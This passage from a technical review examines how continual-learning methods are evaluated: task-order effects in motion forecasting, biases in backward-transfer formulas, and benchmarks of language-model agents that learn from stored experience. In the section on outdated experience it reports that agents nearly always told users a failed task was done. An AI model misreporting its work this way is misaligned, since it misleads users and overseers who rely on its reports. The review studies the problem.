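| Current-task error, distance | 71.3 | 69.6 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 16.0 |
| Current-task error, miss rate | 64.6 | 58.3 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 23.4 |
| Backward transfer, distance | 76.3 | 75.7 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| Backward transfer, miss rate | 91.3 | 89.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

Task order accounts for 65% to 91% of the variation, and the choice of algorithm accounts for less than 4%. But 90% to 99% of the order effect comes from which task is first, and one task causes most of that, so comparing algorithms on one order may be more useful than the first two figures suggest.

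### One small task, learned first

When training started with task A, the error just after that first stage averaged 21.5 m and ranged from 4.7 to 42.9 m across runs. When training started with any other task, the average was between 1.0 and 2.8 m. In the later stages of the A-first runs, the current-task error averaged only 1.16 m. Averaged over all four stages, it was (21.5 + 3 × 1.16) / 4 = 6.25 m, of which the first stage contributed 5.4 m.

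The network can learn task A under other conditions. Its error just after learning A was 3.3 m when A came second, 1.9 m when it came third and 1.2 m when it came last. By the end of the stream, the average error on A was close to 1 m wherever A had come in the order.

This failure is therefore weak evidence about continual learning. In the first stage the network has nothing to forget and no earlier skill to build on, so it is training from scratch on 5,378 examples. Task A also has the highest median speed of the four tasks, and Li and colleagues can't tell whether its size or its unusual traffic caused the failure. Starting some runs with 5,378 randomly chosen intersection records would help to separate the two. If those runs also had errors near 20 m, size would be the more likely cause.

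A benchmark with one fixed order may never reveal the problem. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SyReM and tested it on eleven tasks from the same data collection. An intersection with 33,456 training cases came first and the German merging site came ninth, so a network had already learned a great deal about traffic before it reached the small site.

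Leaving the first stage out of the current-task error changes the split considerably.

| Without the first stage | Order | Of which, first task | Algorithm | Interaction | Training chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-task error, distance | 25.6 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 20.2 | 52.0 |
| Current-task error, miss rate | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 49.2 |

Order now explains about a quarter of the variation, and training chance about half. Some of order's share is noise, because averages of only a few runs would differ even if order had no effect. By Li and colleagues' rule, noise alone would produce an order share of about 6% for distance. Order therefore still has a real effect, and between half and two-thirds of that effect depends on where task A falls in the sequence.

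The interaction between algorithm and order matters more to someone choosing an algorithm. For distance, noise alone would give the interaction a share of about 19%, and the observed share is 20%. For the miss rate, noise would give 18% and the observed share is 24%, which is weak evidence of a real interaction. So once the first stage is removed, there is little evidence that which algorithm does best depends on the order.

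### A complete reversal from run-to-run noise

Two of the 24 orders differ only in which of the last two tasks comes first, but swapping those tasks completely reverses the ranking of the four algorithms. The table gives the current-task error in metres, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Algorithm | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.25 ± 0.46 | 4.98 ± 2.49 |
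| Dark experience replay | 6.17 ± 2.13 | 6.67 ± 2.39 |
| SyReM | 7.17 ± 3.71 | 6.55 ± 2.48 |
| GSM | 6.08 ± 1.36 | 8.00 ± 3.49 |

The last two stages can't produce differences this large in the averages. Plain fine-tuning's scores on the two orders differ by 3.3 m, but in A-first runs the three stages after the first contribute only about 0.9 m in total to the current-task error. So the averages don't show that GSM suits streams that end with roundabouts or that plain fine-tuning suits streams that end with intersections.

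Nearly all of the difference must come from the first stage, which is the same in both orders, and the ranking had already reversed by the end of it. Li and colleagues trained each order separately, so every run learned task A again from new random parameters, and the outcome of that stage varies greatly between runs.

A larger gap between algorithms doesn't rule out luck. On the order A, C, B, D, SyReM led with 3.31 m and the runner-up had 6.23 m, a gap of 3.65 times their pooled standard deviation. But SyReM's three runs on this order had an average first-stage error of 10.7 m, compared with 18.5 m across all its runs that started with A. The procedure up to that point doesn't depend on the later tasks, so SyReM was probably lucky in all three runs, and their chance agreement would make the standard deviation misleadingly small.

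An experimenter could avoid such false reversals by training the network once on each opening sequence that several task orders share, saving it, and continuing each order from the saved copy. For four tasks, this takes 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 training stages per algorithm and repeat, instead of 96. But each algorithm would learn task A first only three times instead of 18, which would make the estimate of its average cold-start error less precise.

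### When a bad start looks like improvement

The bad first stage raises current-task error, but it makes backward transfer look excellent. The basic formula for backward transfer compares the error on each task after the last stage with the error just after learning it. Li and colleagues instead make the comparison after every stage and average over stages:

B = (1/(N−1)) · Σᵣ (1/(r−1)) · Σᵢ [R(r, i) − R(i, i)], over stages r from 2 to N and earlier tasks i from 1 to r−1

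Here R(r, i) is the error on the i-th task after stage r, so a negative value means improvement.

With four tasks, the first task's initial error R(1, 1) enters the comparison after all three later stages. After stage 2 it is the only earlier task and has the full weight of 1. After stage 3 it shares the weight with one other task, and after stage 4 with two others. Its total weight is

(1/3) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18

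The initial error on the second task has a weight of (1/3) · (1/2 + 1/3) = 5/18, and the initial error on the third has a weight of (1/3) · (1/3) = 2/18. The first task's weight falls in longer streams but stays well above an equal share. With ten tasks, it is 0.31, compared with an equal share of 0.11.

Suppose a learner's error on the first task is 20 m just after learning it and 1 m at every later test, while its errors on the other tasks never change. A second learner is identical except that its error on the first task is 1 m from the start. The two predict equally well from the second stage onwards. The second learner's backward transfer is 0, but the first learner's depends on which formula the experimenter uses.

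| Comparison | Weight of first task | Second | Third | First learner's backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last stage only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −6.3 m |
| All pairs of stage and earlier task, equally | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −9.5 m |
| All stages, equally | 11/18 | 5/18 | 2/18 | −11.6 m |

All three formulas are called backward transfer. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses the one in the first row, and *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) uses the one in the second. Even the basic formula gives the learner with the terrible start a better score, and averaging over stages strengthens this bias. Forgetting measured from the best earlier value would be 0 for both learners, because the initial 20 m would no longer be the reference.

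The experiment shows the same pattern. In the A-first runs, the weighted initial error was 13.69 m and the later error on old tasks was 1.46 m, so backward transfer was −12.23 m. Over all 24 orders, this effect was large enough to make plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, score almost as well as the best algorithm.

| Algorithm | Backward transfer, all 24 orders | Backward transfer, 18 orders not starting with A | Final error, mean | Final error, range over orders |
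|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.3 m | 0.6 m | 1.63 m | 1.18–2.14 m |
| Dark experience replay | −1.9 m | 0.7 m | 1.63 m | 1.17–2.34 m |
| SyReM | −2.8 m | −0.1 m | 1.08 m | 0.87–1.99 m |
| GSM | −3.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.43 m | 1.03–2.44 m |

GSM leads the first column by 0.03 m, entirely because of the six A-first orders. In the other 18 orders, SyReM has the best backward transfer. It also has the lowest final error, the counterpart of average final accuracy.

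The orders also rank differently by final error. The A-first runs had by far the worst current-task error, but their average final error was 1.28 m, compared with about 1.5 m for each of the other starting tasks. This is possibly because these runs never end on A, the small, unusual task, and training on it last could pull the network away from the other three.

### Which leads hold up

Li and colleagues call the leader on an order separable if its gap to the runner-up exceeds the pooled standard deviation of the two algorithms over their three runs. For current-task error, the leader was separable in 4 of the 24 orders when measured by distance and in 2 when measured by miss rate. The corresponding counts were 10 and 11 for backward transfer, and 17 and 16 for final error.

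The criterion is lenient. If four algorithms were equally good and their errors followed a normal curve with the same spread, the leader would still be separable in about one order in seven, or 3 of 24. The counts for current-task error are about what chance would produce, so leading on any one order is very weak evidence of a better algorithm. The counts for final error are far higher than chance would produce, and SyReM is the leader in every separable case.

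Averages over all the orders are more precise because each combines 72 runs. Li and colleagues assessed them with a bootstrap. For each order and algorithm, they repeatedly drew three runs, with replacement, from the three available, and recorded which algorithm had the lowest average. SyReM had the lowest final error in essentially all of 5,000 draws. It came first for current-task distance in only 71%, so its lead there is uncertain. For backward transfer by distance, GSM came first in 51% and plain fine-tuning in 46%.

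Li and colleagues also tried weights that emphasise orders with task A near the start. These weights raised SyReM's current-task error from 2.33 to 3.01 m and plain fine-tuning's from 2.94 to 3.76 m, but left the ranking of all four algorithms unchanged. This is a mild test of stability, because the new weights are not very different from equal weights and Li and colleagues had picked the distance measure behind them from 300 candidates after seeing the results.

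The 24-order study shares three of its five authors with SyReM, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result is still fairly credible, because the team released the data for every run and GSM, which two of them helped to create, did not win. However, the bootstrap covers only randomness in training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that random initialisation generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data. The result can therefore be nearly certain for these recordings but less certain for new ones.

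### How far the result carries

The finding that order matters more than the algorithm comes from one kind of forecasting, one network and four tasks, the smallest of which has 10 to 25 times less data than the others. Split CIFAR-100 has tasks of equal size, and many current methods start from a pre-trained network, so the first stage would not fail for the same reason in either case. The 65% to 91% range is therefore a poor estimate for such benchmarks.

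*Enhancing knowledge retention for continual learning with domain-specific adapters and features gating* (2025) reports a different pattern in a small experiment covering all six orders of three image datasets. Mean accuracy varied only from 65.7% to 67.6%, and which dataset came first accounts for about 6% of the variation between the six results. The paper describes the impact of order as significant, but with one result per order, much of the two-point range could be chance variation in training.

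Task order can matter for reasons other than a cold start. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence trained networks on 14 sets of six synthetic tasks. Changing both the task order and the random seed affected accuracy and forgetting significantly more than changing the seed alone.

In other benchmarks, the choice of method can easily matter more than the order of tasks. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a pre-trained language model and trained it on ten biomedical datasets in eight orders. Plain fine-tuning averaged 28.5% final accuracy, while a method that gives each task its own small modules averaged 72.5%. The modular method beat replay in every order, by 9 to 15 points. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, ranked three methods the same way in three orders, although EWC's performance fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in one of them.

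When two methods perform similarly, a lucky task order can decide which one scores higher. In *MedCL-Bench*, replay averaged 60.3% and L2, a simple weight penalty, averaged 59.1%, but replay led by 7.8 points on one order and L2 led by 9.0 on another. Zeng and colleagues compared methods with a sign-flip test and found no reliable difference between these two. The test takes the difference between two methods on each order, reverses the signs in every possible combination, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

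The usual three orders are too few for the same test to find a significant difference, however large the margin. If one method wins on all n orders, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, the smallest the test can give. That is 0.008 for eight orders, 0.03 for six, and 0.25 for three.

Even with a good sample of orders, a ranking can depend on other choices. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five methods over 11 orders on each of five datasets, and varied how much of the network they trained, from only the last block to the whole network. The rankings often changed with this choice. Accuracy also varied widely across orders, so some of these changes may be noise, like the reversal in the driving experiment.

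### Figures a comparison should report

Li and colleagues recommend stating the distribution of orders and reporting results for each order and each starting task. They also recommend reporting the final error and the error without the first stage alongside the usual scores, and choosing any weights before seeing the results. With more than a few tasks, there are too many orders to run them all, so they suggest a random sample in which each task comes first equally often.

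Together with the other evidence, this suggests that a comparison of two methods should include:

- the orders, the weight of each one, and the number of repeats per order;
- final error or accuracy for each method, with the mean and the worst order, and a separate result for any deliberately hard order, such as one built with EDGE;
- current-task error with and without the first stage, and the first-stage error for each starting task;
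- backward transfer with its exact formula, next to the initial and later errors that it subtracts;
- the variation between repeats on the same order, separately from the variation between orders;
- the difference between the two methods on each order, with an interval for the average difference.

Bouthillier and colleagues would also report the probability that one method beats the other in a single run. This is often the most useful figure for someone who will deploy a model once, on a task order they can't choose. In the biomedical comparison, replay beat L2 on six of the eight orders, so a hospital that picked replay for its slightly higher average would have had the worse model on the other two.

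## Testing language models that learn during use

Most of the methods described so far learn by changing a network's parameters. A system built on a language model can also learn by keeping a record of earlier work and reading it before the next problem. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, covers both routes with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ is the model's parameters, or weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is new experience and U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. Fine-tuning changes θ. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a command line, usually leaves θ alone and changes s. Its store can contain the whole conversation, written notes or reusable scripts.

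When the weights change, forgetting means that performance on an earlier task falls after later training, just as it does for image classifiers. When the weights stay fixed, erasing s restores the original model, so learning can't permanently damage it, but the system can still lose what it recorded. The history may outgrow the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), a summary may omit an important detail, or a search may return the wrong notes.

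An agent can also perfectly remember something that is no longer true. A test that measures only recall would still give it a perfect score.

### Gain on six kinds of work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which experience should help. Its 301 problems come from six domains: fixing bugs in two code repositories, tracking which radio channels are in use, estimating survival from a series of medical studies, answering questions about a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure, such as a poker opponent's fixed habits. The designers invented most of this structure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in pre-training.

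In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. A system that has noted such facts needs fewer queries.

After question 20, the database changes. For example, current electronics prices appear in a new column, while the old column keeps the old values. A query that worked before can still run without an error but return a wrong number. This is concept drift, which most of the other domains don't have. The radio channels, for instance, never change, although more become visible over time.

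Gain on a problem is the reward a system earns with its accumulated experience minus the reward it earns on the same problem without it:

g = r(with experience) − r(without experience)

To combine domains with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

where R is the average reward over all the problems in a domain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.551 on the database questions with experience and 0.205 without it. Its normalised gain is (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44%.

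Normalised reward uses the same formula but replaces R_without with a fixed reference, GPT-5.4's score without experience. It measures how good a system is, whether or not it learned anything during the test. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history won 340 big blinds (a unit of betting) over 120 hands, and GPT-5.4 won 96 with the same set-up. But Sonnet won 317 without any experience, so its normalised gain was 3%.

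Gain can also be misleading on its own. In the medical studies, a version of Sonnet 4.6 that kept its own notes had the highest gain and the lowest reward of the twelve systems. Its gain was high because it had done very badly without the notes.

### How large is the lead of the simplest method?

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context scored highest on both measures, with a normalised gain of 25.4% and a normalised reward of 22.3%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach beats dedicated memory systems. The table gives results for six of the twelve systems, in percent. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a "playbook" that it updates after each problem. The last column shows the average gain over the other five domains, recalculated from the published totals for each domain.

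| System | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Gain without sales forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 16.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.8 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 12.7 |
| Own notes, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 6.9 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 7.6 |

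The conclusion holds against ACE, which also cost the most to run, and against the systems that kept their own notes, but not against Mem0, which had practically the same gain as the full history when both used GPT-5.4. Sales forecasting, which has only 12 problems, supplies nearly half of the leader's total. Without it, the top three systems are less than a point apart.

The error margins are also too narrow. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it, and the margins cover only the variation among runs with experience. The baseline can vary widely too. In poker, the five systems that used GPT-5.4 won between 65 and 142 big blinds without experience. Differences in their set-ups may explain part of that spread, but the spread is larger than most of the gains in poker.

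Averages over domains also hide some clear losses. Gain was negative in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and domain. Many of these losses were small enough to be noise, but Sonnet 4.6's loss in poker was not. It won 115 big blinds with its own notes, compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh.

The models in these tests are no longer the latest. Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, still lists the same twelve systems on its public *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, although its other leaderboards include successors such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard's averages also differ somewhat from the paper's, and they show the same gain for Claude Code as for the full history.

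*Continual Learning Exam* tested a newer model, Opus 5, which passed 47.7% of 600 levels when run in Claude Code, the best result among 17 configurations. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The score is a completion rate, so a stronger model would raise it without learning anything during the test. Measuring how much an agent improves by learning would require running the same agent on the same levels with its memory erased.

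### A positive average that hides harm

Suppose a system without experience scores 0.5 per problem both before and after a change. With experience, it scores 0.8 per problem on the 20 problems before the change and 0.4 per problem on the 20 after it.

| Problems | With experience | Without | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +60% |
| 21–40 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −20% |
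| All 40 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +20% |

A normalised gain of 20% would put this system level with Mem0. But from problem 21 onwards, the system would do better with its memory erased. The average also depends on where the test stops. At −0.1 per problem, 60 problems after the change would cancel the whole benefit.

Asawa and colleagues' tables give one total for all 40 database questions, so they can't show whether this happened. All twelve systems had a positive total, and Claude Code and Mem0 gained more than any system that kept its full history. This could be because a full history preserves too many outdated facts, but those two might have gained their advantage before the migration.

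Gain is split into two parts, called stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each switch to a new variant of a task, when the system has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems. This split would reveal little of the harm in the constructed case. The losses after the change reduce the normalised gain by 10 percentage points, but only half a point comes from problem 21, the first after the change. The other 9.5 points would count against plasticity, where the earlier benefits would outweigh them.

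Asawa and colleagues write that agents commonly hold on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback contradicts them. The two failures they document in detail are different, and neither agent was relying on outdated facts. In one, an agent forecasting sales reacted too strongly to a single round. It decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. One round later, it decided that this was too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year. In the other, an agent ignored relevant evidence from several medical studies it had seen and gave the same survival estimates for 28 of 36 patient groups.

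### When experienced agents do worse than beginners

A later experiment isolates the harm from outdated experience. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks with a calendar, a to-do list or an email program. Each program had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. After an agent completed a task successfully, it received a similar one on either the same version or the other. Nobody told the agent when the version changed, and the program accepted requests in the old form without an error. The researchers tested each change in both directions, so the version after the change was not always the harder one.

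When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. The gain from experience was therefore +0.37 before a change and −0.40 after it. In a stream with equal numbers of tasks from before and after the change, the average gain would be about −0.02, and experience would seem to make no difference.

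With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. A single search would have found the answer, but at most 6% of the agents with outdated experience looked it up before acting. Some copied an old field name even when the tool's current definition listed the new one. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

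More experience made the problem worse. Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Compared with valid experience, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had stored it as notes or scripts.

The obvious remedies were unreliable. Telling agents that the service had changed and adding version numbers to the tool descriptions raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session). When the documentation lacked the answer, even the instruction next to the request barely helped. Telling agents to check the stored result after each action worked better,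 with 91% success when the documentation was complete and 69% when it was incomplete, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

Researchers often write an agent's history themselves instead of letting the agent produce it through its own actions. When Xu and colleagues wrote histories that included a step checking the result, agents copied the checking too, and their success rate after a change was 88% instead of 46%. A benchmark that used such histories would miss about four-fifths of the harm.

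These programs are small and artificial, with one silent change each. Many real services would instead reject an outdated request, which would alert the agent. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its result after every action and nearly always recovered, so the failure is not inevitable.

Newer models may also cope well when the change is milder and feedback is plentiful. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents work out a hidden decision rule by trying cases, and the rule then changes without notice. The agents see how much reward they earn, so a drop can alert them to the change. Removing the change raised scores by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol, which scored 62%, so most of that model's errors had some other cause.

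GPT-6 Sol scored only 48% on a separate measure of whether it had identified what changed. It still lost little reward, partly because the designers limited the changes to ones with moderate effects on the best action. That small loss therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would handle a reversed priority scale.

People's circumstances change, just as tools do. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which new information makes a stored memory invalid. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old information was still true. They also had trouble recognizing that one change can undermine other memories, as when a move to another city makes a note about someone's commute useless.

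### Memory that decays without any change

Stored experience can make an agent perform worse even if its environment stays the same. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that keep rewriting their notes into general lessons. The agents grouped unrelated cases together and drew lessons that were too general, and each new version built on the errors of the last. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the same problems its notes came from. This decline is the closest counterpart to catastrophic forgetting in a system with fixed weights.

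Retrieval can cause a similar loss even when every note is kept. *LifeMem* (2026) attributes the negative backward transfer of earlier memory methods to crowded memories returning irrelevant examples. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this more directly on a stream of code repairs. It kept the stored skills the same and varied only which types of task could retrieve them. This determined whether a skill useful for one type of task raised or lowered overall performance.

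The same problem weakens replay, one of the more dependable remedies in image benchmarks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which simply showing an agent its past episodes helped little, because irrelevant ones used up the context. A network trained on old examples avoids this because it doesn't have to process them again for every new problem.

Some reports that memory methods do harm rest on small differences. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% of 165 general research questions correctly without memory. All the existing memory methods scored lower, while the paper's own method reached 52.2%. The best existing method scored 47.5%, which is about one question fewer than the model without memory. This is reasonable evidence that the existing methods gave no benefit, but weak evidence that the best of them did harm.

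Task order also affects agents with memory, though the one direct measurement found a small effect. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and randomness in the model's output produced 1.1. If the two are independent, order accounts for 73% of their combined variance. But a standard deviation of 1.8 points would seldom reverse the ranking of methods as far apart as the paper's own, at 67.9%, and a rival at 59.7%.

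### Updating the weights

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a developer with a new collection of text has to retrain a language model from scratch. They compared a weak shift, from one English collection to another, with a strong one, from English to German. They raised the learning rate again at the start of the new data, lowered it gradually, and mixed in some of the old text. For both shifts, models with 405 million parameters updated this way matched models trained from scratch on all the data. A model with 10 billion parameters did so for the weak shift.

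Replay needed 25% old text in the mixture for the strong shift, compared with 5% for the weak one. This is good evidence that developers can avoid large losses when they have the old data and know when the new data begin. However, each comparison involved a single change between two very large collections, so the results provide little evidence about a model that goes through many small updates in an unpredictable order.

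Sequential fine-tuning comes closer to that situation, and it can cause severe losses in performance. In Zeng and colleagues' biomedical comparison, plain fine-tuning scored 44 points lower than using separate modules for each task, and task order could determine which of two similar methods scored higher.

Model size can also change the ranking. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, fine-tuned models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a support request. Their method combines replay with a penalty for changing earlier decisions. It accepts an update only if accuracy improves on held-out new data at the 10% significance level and falls by no more than 5 points on older data.

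On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this method averaged 70.5% and beat replay, EWC, LwF and plain fine-tuning with all three random seeds. On a model with 4 billion, it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below them, which Saeed and colleagues attribute to the cautious test. A developer who had tried only the smaller model would have picked a method that did slightly worse on the larger one. Plain fine-tuning was among the methods that did better on the larger model, so forgetting can't have lowered that model's scores much on this four-stage sequence.

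### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A model can stay accurate on old tasks while changing how it reaches its answers. Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, studied this in models that answer questions about pictures, charts and scanned documents. On a familiar test, a model that reads the total from a scanned bill and one that guesses a typical total may both be right, but the one that guesses will fail when the bills change.

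To find out what a model relies on, they hide one source of evidence at a time, such as the text in an image, and record how much the model's loss rises. The rises, scaled to add up to 1, give a profile q of the evidence behind an answer. The drift between an earlier and a later version of the model is

G = average of Σₘ |qₘ(earlier) − qₘ(later)|, over old test questions

where m runs over the sources of evidence. Suppose that for the scanned bill, an earlier version's profile is 0.7 for the text in the image, 0.2 for the rest of the picture and 0.1 for the wording of the question. After more training, it is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Then G is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.0, halfway to the maximum of 2, even if the answer hasn't changed. The main source of evidence has also switched from the bill to the question.

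In a pilot study with eight successive tasks, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old tasks by an average of 2.7 points. Adding distillation, which trains the model to keep giving its earlier outputs, reduced the loss to 1.6 points. But 66.3% of the comparisons under distillation showed a small loss of accuracy together with a large change in the evidence the model used, compared with 14.4% under plain fine-tuning. The effect was strongest for charts, documents and text in images, where models moved towards easier guesses.

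The gap between 66.3% and 14.4% probably exaggerates the difference in drift between the two methods. A comparison counts as hidden drift only if accuracy has barely fallen, and a method that protects accuracy will have more comparisons that meet this condition. Plain fine-tuning could cause just as much drift overall, but with a visible loss of accuracy. Comparing the two methods' average drift would be fairer. A change in the evidence a model uses can also be an improvement, for example if the model stops guessing and starts reading the chart.

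The paper proposes penalising changes in the evidence profile during training. In the paper's experiments, this led to less drift and higher final accuracy than other methods that store no old examples. The lower drift is almost guaranteed, because the penalty targets what the test measures. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the profiles matter. An even more convincing test would change the documents after training and check whether the models with the most drift lose the most accuracy.

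Saeed and colleagues cite work in which sequential fine-tuning made a model's uncertainty estimates unreliable before it lowered accuracy. Software that acts automatically on a model's confidence could therefore cause harm while the accuracy matrix still shows no problem.

### Which failures carry over from image benchmarks

"Assumed" in this table marks a failure that these experiments on language models did not test.

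| Failure in earlier benchmarks | Updated weights | Stored experience |
|---|---|---|
| Later learning damages earlier skills | Shown | Shown for notes that an agent rewrites |
| Task order changes scores | Shown on biomedical tasks | Shown on simulated chores |
| Old knowledge does harm after a change | Assumed | Shown |
| Performance drops just after a change, then recovers | Assumed | Assumed |
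| Moving a task boundary changes the forgetting score | Assumed | Assumed |
| The ability to learn declines over hundreds of tasks | Assumed | Assumed |

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. The effect of task boundaries comes from how the accuracy matrix is calculated, so it should appear wherever researchers use one. The temporary drop after a change probably also occurs in fine-tuning, because it arises when a protective penalty or replay produces almost no gradient at first. That explanation doesn't apply to an agent with fixed weights. Continued training can't degrade such an agent's network either, though the agent in Xu and colleagues' experiment relied increasingly on old habits, which might look similar to a user.

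Comparing the two routes to learning is harder because researchers test them separately. Fine-tuning studies mostly report forgetting, agent studies mostly report reward or gain, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights. Researchers could compare both routes on the database task by using three copies of a model. One would keep its full history, another would keep notes, and the third would update its weights after every question. They would report gain separately for the questions before and after the migration.

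At the end, all three copies would answer some of the early questions again, once using the current database and once using a saved version of the old one. Each time, they would be told clearly which database they were using. If a system failed only on the old database, it would have forgotten that database, which may not matter to its user. Failure only on the current database would mean that the system still relied on outdated facts.
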